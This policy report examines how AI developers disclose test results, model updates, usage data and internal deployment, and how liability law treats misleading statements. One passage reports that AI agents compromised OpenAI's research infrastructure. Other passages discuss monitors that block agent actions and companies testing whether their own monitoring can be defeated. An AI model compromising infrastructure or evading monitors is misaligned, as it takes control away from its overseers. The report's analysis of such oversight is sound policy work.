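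### How much developers disclose

The broadest yearly measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 edition gave developers an average score of 58 out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen to about 41. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. Part of the fall comes from changes in method, as the team rewrote the indicators, added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and collected the information itself for six companies that did not submit reports. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed, and Meta's score halved.

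The overall score is a poor guide to the quality of test reporting, because only 14 of the 100 indicators concern a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. On these, the companies did reasonably well at publishing results, but Wan and colleagues found that they generally gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions may simply have memorized the answers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders can rarely confirm a description of training data from the finished model alone.

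In a much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 individual published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never had. The data came from a community database, which may have missed settings published elsewhere.

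In the survey, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so there was no second measurement to compare them with. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Different test settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers cannot check this unless the reports include the settings.

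Developers report even less about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

Even a complete test report describes a model at one moment, and developers keep changing models after release. They can adjust the model itself, its standing instructions, its safety filters, or the system that decides which model answers a request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a model behaves but that the developer does not publicly tie to a named version and date. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host other companies' models. One researcher scored the nine developers on 29 questions, worth up to 37 points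 in total, using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author checked the evidence.

The average was 16.4 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. All nine developers gave their models dated or numbered names, and seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic identified the exact released version it had tested, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores across several internal versions. Reporting the highest score is the cautious choice for a dangerous ability, but the figure may not describe the model that customers use. None of the nine offered outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one in the safety report.

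Model names can be misleading too. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Replicate, a hosting company, avoids this problem by labeling each model with a hash, a code calculated from the model's contents, so evaluators can later check that they are using an identical copy. The study measured only what companies disclose, so a missing disclosure does not mean that a model secretly changed, only that outsiders would struggle to find out if it had.

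Contracts can discourage outsiders from testing models themselves. Six of the nine developers either banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses in terms broad enough to cover it. Cohere, which had the second-highest transparency score, explicitly banned benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause against competing uses, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among its concerns. However, the two companies also tested each other's models by agreement that summer.

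### Which figures can an outsider check?

A test report with every item from both standards would let a reader understand a score, but outsiders would need access to the test and the model to confirm it.

| Type of figure | Example | What an outsider can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public test, public model** | GPT-6 Astra's score on HealthBench Professional | Run the same test and compare scores | Unpublished runs, undisclosed settings, and any overlap with training data |
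| **Private test, public model** | OpenAI's accuracy test on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged | Build a similar test, or rely on the test's owner if that is not the developer | The questions, the answer key and the grading |
| **Any test, unreleased model** | Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, on Anthropic's test of finding software flaws | Nothing, unless the developer grants access | Nearly everything |

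Even in the best case, a rerun catches only large errors. If the developer and an outsider each run a 100-task test once on a model with a true rate of 40%, chance alone will typically make their scores differ by about 7 points. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when the gap reaches about 14 points. A badly misconfigured test could produce a gap that size, but publishing the best of five runs usually would not.

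Outsiders also can't repeat tests on a model once every service has dropped it, unless the developer has published the weights, which anyone can copy and keep. For example, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, and Amazon's hosting service listed it only until September.

Questions in private tests are less likely to end up in training data. When an independent organisation owns the test, it can keep the questions secret and still check the developer's score, as SecureBio did with o3 and o1. A developer's own private test has the same protection against leaks but no outside owner who could repeat it.

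Most figures that matter for catastrophic risk concern unreleased models. Developers often test for dangerous abilities on versions without safeguards, which they have good reason not to release, and on models that only their own staff use. Outsiders can most easily check scores for coding or medical advice, where a mistake mainly hurts customers, but they generally need the developer's permission to check results on weapons and cyberattacks.

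## What should developers disclose about how their models are used?

Almost everything outsiders know about how people use a model comes from the company that runs it. The state laws on frontier AI do not require developers to publish usage data, although several large companies publish some by choice. The main federal bill on the subject would standardise these disclosures but keep them voluntary.

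### Why governments and researchers want usage data

Most of the political interest concerns jobs. Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI* reported that in March 2026 nine senators from both parties asked the federal statistical agencies to collect more data on AI and work because existing studies had conflicting results. Usage data could give an earlier warning of job losses than employment statistics. If lawyers' use of AI rose sharply, for example, a state could expand retraining before law firms cut staff. Brookings' *Counting AI* recommends an index of AI use by industry and region partly for this reason. But heavy use may not mean that jobs will disappear, since the same tool can replace one worker and make another more productive. Researchers would have to compare usage with hiring and pay to tell which is happening.

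Usage data can also show how many users are in trouble. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of this alongside the model update described in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of a possible mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), so these percentages came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Nobody outside OpenAI could have estimated these numbers, even roughly.

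Data on a developer's own use of its models can also show regulators how researchers respond when one model is restricted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July, after which OpenAI shut down part of its training system and restarted it with new restrictions. In August, it restricted its Astra model further because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber abilities. Over the next week, the computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the difference. A regulator considering a pause on one dangerous model would want to know that researchers may move the computing power to another.

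### What developers publish by choice

Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people bring to the company's Claude models, is probably the most detailed regular series. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition had used a single week. Automated classifiers sorted the conversations by purpose, by the occupation that usually performs such a task, and by what Claude produced. Claude does at least some of the sorting. Anthropic explained in an earlier edition that it derives several measures by asking Claude a fixed set of questions about every sampled conversation.

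The results are detailed enough to show that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. About 17% of conversations produced an explanation and 15% a document or report. According to *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* in The Decoder, the previous edition covered one million conversations from February, and the ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of traffic on Claude's main website, down from 24% three months before.

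These figures describe Claude's users, who are not typical of all AI users. The index also misses companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud service, because it counts traffic from business software only when it reaches Anthropic directly. Anthropic infers occupations from tasks and acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify users' jobs. A shopkeeper who uses Claude to draft her own lease would add to the total for legal work, though she isn't a lawyer.

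OpenAI has published similar research. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, also relied on automated classifiers, and concluded that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. It covered only consumer accounts, which leaves out the business plans that many employers buy. The 70% is hard to compare with Anthropic's 35% because OpenAI counted messages and Anthropic counted conversations, a year apart, with different categories and different customers. The two figures therefore don't establish that people use ChatGPT mainly for fun and Claude mainly for work, though there may be some truth in that.

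### The Workforce Transparency Act

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced a bill on April 30, 2026 that could make such reports comparable. Under the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), AI companies and their business customers could send usage data to the Labor Department. The department would set the task categories after public consultation and issue non-binding guidance on the format. The bill lists four kinds of data:

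- the share of interactions that go to each broad type of task, such as writing, coding or translation
- the same breakdown by state or metropolitan area
- the same breakdown by adult age range
- changes in these patterns over time

All four describe how interactions divide up without giving the total number. A company could report that 20% of its interactions in Ohio concerned coding without revealing whether that meant ten thousand or ten million. The list is not exhaustive, so a company could volunteer totals, but the bill doesn't require them.

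Companies could submit only data at least 91 days old, and a first submission could reach back two years. The delay presumably protects commercial information, and it does little harm to studies of slow changes in the labour market. It would matter more in a period like the summer of 2026, when agent use inside AI companies changed within weeks.

The bill also bars companies from submitting personal data, trade secrets, anything their customer contracts forbid them to share, and anything they have promised to protect in their own policies. A company could therefore prevent the disclosure of a whole category of data by rewording its privacy policy, whether or not that was the purpose. Contracts are a bigger problem because large employers often negotiate strict confidentiality terms, so the data on AI use that bears most directly on jobs is also the most likely to be missing.

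The department would combine the submissions in a public database, but it could not attribute any figure to a particular company, and the submissions would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. This should make companies more willing to take part. It would also prevent outsiders from comparing what a company told the government with what it told customers and investors, which is one of the few checks available to them.

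Federal agencies could not treat a company's decision to stay out as evidence against it. That rule suits a voluntary scheme, but companies with favorable data are more likely to take part. If the makers of coding tools joined and the makers of companion chatbots did not, the database would overstate coding's share of AI use, and readers might not be able to tell which companies were missing. The department could seek a court order against a participant that knowingly and willfully misrepresented its data, but the bill would not let it inspect the underlying records.

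Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have endorsed the bill, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, has also endorsed it, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told lawmakers that they "cannot stop there", FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reported. The Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and as of July the tracking site wtfvote.us listed no further action (*Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their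 AI agenda as still unclear.

### Proposals and laws that compel reports

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a much tougher draft in March 2026. CFO Dive reported that it would require public companies and some private ones to tell the Labor Department every quarter about layoffs, role changes and other job effects linked to AI. Companies that failed to report could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and private individuals could sue. Courts could order a company to correct or complete its report, which the voluntary bill allows only for deliberate misrepresentation.

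The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Warner introduced in 2025 with the Republican Josh Hawley, is narrower. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. House members followed with their own version in July 2026, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Warner's support for both bills makes sense, because the voluntary one would collect data from AI companies on how people use their tools, rather than layoff data from employers.

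Since October 1, 2026, employers who carry out a mass layoff in Connecticut have had to tell the state whether their use of AI or other technology was a contributing factor, as the law firm Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) explains. A federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require extra disclosure only when AI was a "substantial factor". Suppose a company cuts 200 jobs because sales have fallen, but would have cut fewer if AI could not cover some of the work. It would probably have to answer yes in Connecticut and could plausibly say no under the federal draft.

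Layoff reports have a more basic weakness, because AI may affect employment without causing layoffs. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate panel in July that the data on young workers in exposed fields are "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", and that some of the slowdown may predate generative AI, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior jobs made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of agents grew, a change that layoff counts would miss.

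Duties to report on harm to users are rarer. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Starting in July 2027, it will require operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The count will be hard to interpret because a chatbot could have a high one by showing a hotline number whenever someone mentions feeling sad, or a reassuringly low one by overlooking most people in danger.

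The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT's search feature under this rule. A user count gives little information about what people do with a service, but regulators can ask the company to explain how it calculated the number and to provide the data behind it.

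| Measure | Who reports | What they report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workforce Transparency Act** | AI companies and business customers, by choice | Use by task, place, age range and period | In Senate committee at last report |
| **Blackburn's draft** | Public companies and some private ones | AI-related layoffs and other job effects, every quarter | Published as a discussion draft |
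| **AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act** | Major companies and federal agencies | AI-related layoffs | Introduced in both chambers |
| **Connecticut's layoff notices** | Employers carrying out mass layoffs | Whether AI or other technology contributed | In force |
| **California's SB 243** | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals each year | In force, with first reports due from July 2027 |
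| **EU Digital Services Act** | Online platforms and search engines | Average monthly users in the EU | In force |

### Use inside the company

None of these measures would reveal much about how AI developers use their own models. The Workforce Transparency Act excludes systems that a company designed mainly for its own business. The state laws require summaries of internal use, but these go only to officials, and the laws do not specify which facts the summaries must contain.

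Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill this gap. They are concerned with models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the systems that train other models. They include models that customers can also use, since a public model can do just as much damage with access to the developer's own systems. Their proposed disclosures fall into four groups:

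- **Capabilities:** how in-house models relate to public ones, how they score on a few public tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing runs them
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, how it has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and how the models score on tests of misbehaviour
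- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it would respond to worrying behaviour

One proposal is for companies to publish a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Companies that find the full list too burdensome could report just four items: the worrying behaviours they watch for and their planned responses, how the abilities of their in-house models differ from those of their public ones, the safety measures in place, and the share of training changes that an expert reviews. The last is the most useful to report as a number. If it fell from 90% to 20% in a year, outsiders would learn that people had largely stopped checking how the company builds its models, though the figure wouldn't reveal how the models work.

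Developers can reasonably object that some of this would expose trade secrets, such as which parts of the training process they have automated or that a new model is coming. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish general summaries, delay some details, and give the rest to regulators or outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements. Later events largely support their point about summaries. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their internal use of AI, and OpenAI argued that the law should require companies to publicly track how much AI is speeding up its own development.

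The objection about racing is harder to answer. If one company reveals that it has moved a large share of its computing power to automated research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised figures, or sharing the numbers only in confidence when that would not be enough. Confidentiality solves the problem, but it also hides from the public the figure that would show a race under way. Regulators would still see it, which is better than nothing, but the public would have to rely on them to notice and respond.

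Developers may also fear for their reputations, and Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't remove this risk. They also note METR's concern that pressure to publish could make companies less willing to examine their own practices closely. This seems a real danger, especially for figures that exist only because somebody chose to collect them.

The September disclosures show how much definitions matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a general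 instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the 26% figure on internal records, including workplace messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

Anthropic also disclosed that an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A low block rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitor missed much of what they did wrong. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

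Two companies can publish similar-looking measures that cover different things. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Wilmers and colleagues reported that agent hours at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours by six to one in the same month. These figures don't show that Anthropic was twice as automated. OpenAI's ratio covers its research staff and, by its own account, most but not all of their agent use, while Anthropic's compares "interactive" agents with employees in general.

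An accurate figure can still leave unclear how much models increase researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, estimated that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree. Employee surveys can also be inconclusive. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that the company's survey of how its staff used models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's size and the way it framed the questions.

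Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders will find internal reports hard to verify, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports create a written record that others can use against them. When models are used internally, though, the company and its staff hold almost all the evidence that could contradict that record.

### How a classifier changes the answer

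Many usage figures depend on classifying what each conversation contains. No company can have people read millions of conversations a day, so companies use software, and even a small error rate can make a figure very wrong when the software is looking for something rare.

Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk of suicide, and that a classifier correctly flags 90% of them. Suppose its specificity is 99.9%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99.9% of the users who are not at risk. The correct flags would cover 0.135% of all users (0.9 × 0.15%), and false alarms would add almost 0.1% (0.1% of the other 99.85%). The company would report that about 0.23% of users are at risk, over 50% more than the true figure.

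If the specificity is 99.5%, false alarms rise to about 0.5% of all users and the reported figure to about 0.63%. Among 800 million weekly users, the company would report 5.1 million people at risk when the true number was 1.2 million. Only about one in five of the people it flagged would be at risk, compared with 57% at the higher specificity.

Someone who knows the error rates can also recover the true rate from the reported one, by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. A published figure of 0.15% from a classifier that catches 90% of cases with 99.9% specificity would imply a true rate of only about 0.06%. A classifier with 99.5% specificity could never produce a figure as low as 0.15%, because its false alarms alone would exceed it. So if OpenAI's estimate is a classifier's uncorrected output, that classifier must have given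 false alarms for fewer than about 0.15% of users. Without the error rates, a reader can't tell whether the true rate is close to the published number, well below it, or above it because the classifier missed many people.

Developers have good reasons to keep adjusting their classifiers. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its system for blocking harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was, and said it was changing the thresholds. OpenAI may use a different system to estimate how many users are at risk, but the same problem would arise with either. A lower threshold protects more people but also flags more people who are fine. If a company reported that 0.23% of users were in crisis one year and 0.63% the next, the true share might have nearly tripled, or the company might have changed its threshold.

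A company can publish misleading usage figures without lying. A company that wants a lower figure for risky use could choose a stricter definition of risk and describe the result truthfully, which would also make it hard to prove that the company lied. User counts depend on definitions too, since a user can be anyone who opened the app or only someone who sent a message, and a person with two accounts may count twice.

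### What outsiders can check

Surveys offer the most independent check, because researchers can ask people about AI without the provider's help. The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks as of December 2025, while a Gallup panel found that nearly 26% of workers used it daily or several times a week, according to Brookings. Such surveys can test broad claims. For example, if AI companies reported that use in manufacturing had tripled but manufacturers reported no change, the difference would need explaining. But surveys cannot confirm the number of users in crisis or the share of research that AI leads at one company, and their results depend on definitions. In an earlier Census survey, fewer than 6% of firms used AI in 2018, but the share was 18% when researchers weighted firms by number of employees.

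Congress may improve the surveys. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the subject of the July hearing, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data on their AI adoption. In the House, the AWARE Act would direct the Bureau of Labor Statistics to compile figures on AI use at work, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee's *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI*. Palagashvili suggested linking survey answers to hiring and pay records, which would show what happened to staff at firms that use AI and at those that don't.

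Companies can also survey their own users. Anthropic linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. Respondents thought AI could do more of their work than the usage data for their occupations indicated. This suggests that logs from one product can understate AI's role, since the same person may use several. But Anthropic produced both the usage data and the survey, and its respondents were unusual. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women.

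Token counts are easier to check than most usage figures. Providers measure and bill for use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, so paying customers have their own record in their invoices. An outsider who obtained enough invoices could detect a large exaggeration, but free use produces no invoices, and token counts don't show what people used the tokens for. Brookings' proposed index would convert each provider's count into a common unit, with government standards for the measurement.

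Someone has to read conversations to check a classifier. In the example above, a reviewer who read the conversations of 100 randomly chosen flagged users would expect to find about 57 people truly at risk if the specificity was 99.9%, but only about 21 if it was 99.5%. The difference is so large that a reviewer could usually tell which specificity was correct from a small sample. Missed cases are much harder to find because only about one unflagged user in 6,650 would be at risk. A reviewer would have to read the conversations of roughly 66,500 unflagged users to expect to find ten.

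This kind of check requires the company to keep the conversations, or a representative sample of them, along with the classifier's decisions and the version that made them. Keeping these records conflicts with the privacy of people who may have been in crisis, many of whom would want them deleted as soon as possible. As a compromise, the company could keep a small random sample for a fixed period under strict access rules, with names and other identifying details removed. It could have human experts label the sample before deleting it, and publish the resulting error rates.

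Developers could improve most usage reports with little effort by publishing error rates. They could also give the exact definition of each category, list the products and customers that the figures leave out, and note any change in method since the last report. Readers could then judge whether 0.15% was a sensible estimate, or whether two companies had measured the same thing. They would still have to trust the developer's account of its own logs. Outside records can sometimes expose a large error in user counts or paid use, but only someone with access to the developer's records can check the share of users in crisis, the tasks that AI does inside a company, or the number of dangerous actions that a monitor stopped.

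## How does liability for misleading statements work?

Outsiders can rarely confirm a developer's figures, but the law can punish the developer if someone later shows that a figure was false. California's SB 53 includes a clause on misleading statements. Older laws on advertising and selling shares also apply to AI companies, and some carry much larger penalties.

### California's clause

SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in full, prohibits all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented and complied with their safety frameworks.

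The clause covers statements in general, not only the documents that the act requires, so a blog post, a sales presentation or an interview with the chief executive could count. The subject of a statement matters more than where it appears. OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench score fell outside the clause because a test of medical answers has nothing to do with mass casualties. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning also fell outside it. The clause probably does cover Anthropic's count of the dangerous actions its monitor blocked, because watching AI agents is part of managing the risk of losing control of them. A score on a test of finding software flaws is harder to classify. The developer could argue that ordinary flaws are very different from a billion-dollar cyberattack, and the state could answer that the company uses the same score to judge whether such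 an attack is possible.

A company can also influence which prohibition applies. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A false claim to have followed the voluntary policy would therefore probably not count as a statement about the legal framework. It could still count as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so the separation may make little practical difference.

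The act doesn't define "materially". In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. In consumer law, it is material if it is likely to affect a customer's choice. SB 53 protects the public, so a court would have to decide whose judgement counts, perhaps that of a reasonable official trying to assess the danger. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 35% on a weapons test. Reporting a 36% score as 34% would almost certainly be material, while reporting 12% as 10% probably would not, although both errors are two percentage points.

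Accurate statements can also break the law if they mislead, so a developer that published only the lowest result from several test runs could be liable. A company that says nothing at all has made no statement that could mislead. If the law required the company to publish the missing result, however, the state can seek the same penalty for failure to publish a compliant document.

### The good-faith exception

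The prohibitions don't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An employee who honestly reports a score without noticing an obviously broken configuration acts in good faith, but the company may not have acted reasonably in publishing the score. The state therefore doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and the standard is close to ordinary negligence.

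The act leaves open who has to prove that the exception applies. Under California's usual rules, a party that relies on an exception has to prove it, so the burden would probably fall on the developer. This gives companies a good reason to record how they checked each figure. A judge would probably also look at what careful developers normally do, and voluntary reporting standards such as STREAM could become evidence of that practice.

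The exception depends on what the developer knew when it made the statement. If the developer finds a mistake in a published figure a month later, the original statement remains protected, but the developer could not safely repeat the figure in its next system card.

A recent dispute shows how much the state would have to prove. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR, which saw both the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August 2026, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR was criticising the report's accuracy, not making a legal finding. To win a case, the attorney general would have to show that the pace of AI research bears on catastrophic risk and that the understatement was material. Anthropic could then argue that it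 had acted honestly and reasonably. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company acknowledged in a November filing to investors that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately. That admission would help to show good faith, but it would also raise the question of whether the company's methods for measuring its own progress were reasonable.

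### The penalty

The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so it took in $1 million about every 12 minutes.

The total could be much higher than $1 million, because the act has no rule for counting violations. Suppose a developer publishes a false safety result in a system card, repeats it in a blog post and two interviews, and leaves it online for 90 days. The state could count one false claim, four statements or 90 days, for a maximum penalty of $1 million, $4 million or $90 million. The act penalises a developer that "makes a statement", which fits four violations better than 90. Courts have sometimes counted large numbers of violations under California's consumer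 law. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

Only the attorney general can sue for the SB 53 penalty. A researcher, customer or rival who discovers a false statement can pass on the evidence but can't enforce the clause. SB 53 sets no deadline for suing, so California's general one-year limit on suits over penalties owed to the state may apply. If it does, it could expire long before the end of the five years for which developers must keep the originals of redacted documents.

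SB 53 also doesn't provide for a court order to correct a false statement. Under the act, a developer could pay the penalty and leave the figure online, although doing so would risk a second penalty.

SB 53's penalty section covers only large frontier developers, even though the first prohibition applies to every frontier developer. A company with revenue of $400 million that lies about its model's ability to help with a biological weapon breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. This may be a drafting oversight, or legislators may have wanted to spare smaller companies the cost. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, and California's Unfair Competition Law could fill the gap. It lets public prosecutors sue a business for any unlawful practice, including the violation of a statute that has no suitable penalty of its own.

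### Five other routes

| Route | Fault required | Who can sue or fine | Remedy | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York and Illinois frontier AI laws** | Largely as in California | State attorney general | Civil penalties; in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Half-truths count; leaving out required content is a separate violation |
| **EU AI Act** | Intention or negligence | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Incomplete answers to a formal request count |
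| **Workforce Transparency Act** (bill) | Knowing and willful misrepresentation | Secretary of Labor | Court order only | Companies may decline to report at all |
| **Consumer law: FTC Act, section 5** | None | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Orders to stop; fines mainly for breaking an order or rule | Count if likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important |
| **Consumer law: California's Unfair Competition Law** | None | Public prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | Court orders and repayment; up to $2,500 per violation in suits by prosecutors | Half-truths count; silence counts if there was a duty to disclose |
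| **Securities law: share offerings** | None for the company | Investors who bought the offered shares | Damages based on the fall below the offer price | Count if the rules required the fact or its absence makes another statement misleading |
| **Securities law: later trading** | Intention or recklessness in investors' suits | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors | Damages, fines and court orders | Half-truths count; pure silence does not support an investor's claim |

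The EU can fine a provider for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a company risks a fine if it answers a question about its tests with only the favorable results. The fine doesn't directly cover a misleading press release. The maximum rises with the company's revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes figures that put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, which would cap a fine based on that year at about $138 million. Revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone could raise the cap to roughly $1 billion for a fine based on that year.

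The Workforce Transparency Act is the weakest of the five. Under the bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, a company that carelessly submitted badly wrong usage data would face no penalty. This leniency makes sense for a voluntary scheme, since few companies would volunteer if they risked heavy fines. But it also means that researchers cannot rely on the threat of punishment to make the resulting database accurate.

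Consumer law is better suited to ordinary product claims. Under FTC policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a developer advertises that its model solves 80% of a set of accounting tasks, the commission can ask for the evidence the company had at the time, without running the test itself to disprove the figure. A company without adequate records can be held liable even if the figure is right. This is a strong rule for unverifiable figures because missing records count against the company.

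The FTC's powers to obtain refunds and fines are weaker. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the commission can no longer use its main route to the courts to win refunds for customers. In many first cases, a company would have to stop making the claim and would face large fines only if it repeated the claim. Consumer law also depends on what matters to customers. Few people choose a chatbot because of its score on a virology test, so a false score might not be material under the FTC Act even though it could be very important to public safety.

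### What a stock market listing adds

Securities law became much more relevant to AI claims when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, and its main part is the prospectus that investors receive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. Investors don't have to prove that the company was careless or meant to deceive them.

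In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that AI-assisted research could cause its models to advance faster than its safety measures, and reported that more than half of Fortune 500 companies had each brought it at least $100,000 over a year, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026). It also pointed investors to its economic index of how people use Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). By Mowshowitz's reading, using AI to build better AI was the core of its business plan. A misleading account of how fast AI is accelerating research could therefore matter to investors as well as to safety officials.

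Anthropic changed its description of that acceleration within eight days. In the amendment of November 2, it told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress" but had not found that any current model exceeded it, UA.News reported. On November 5, METR published its estimate of the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from that report and Anthropic's policy that the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold. In the amendment of November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, and that it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

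These dates don't prove that METR's report caused the change, since Anthropic had already told investors that it was still evaluating the data. But the change affected the company's legal position, because some courts have held that a company misleads investors when it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so the company could replace the earlier wording before selling any shares.

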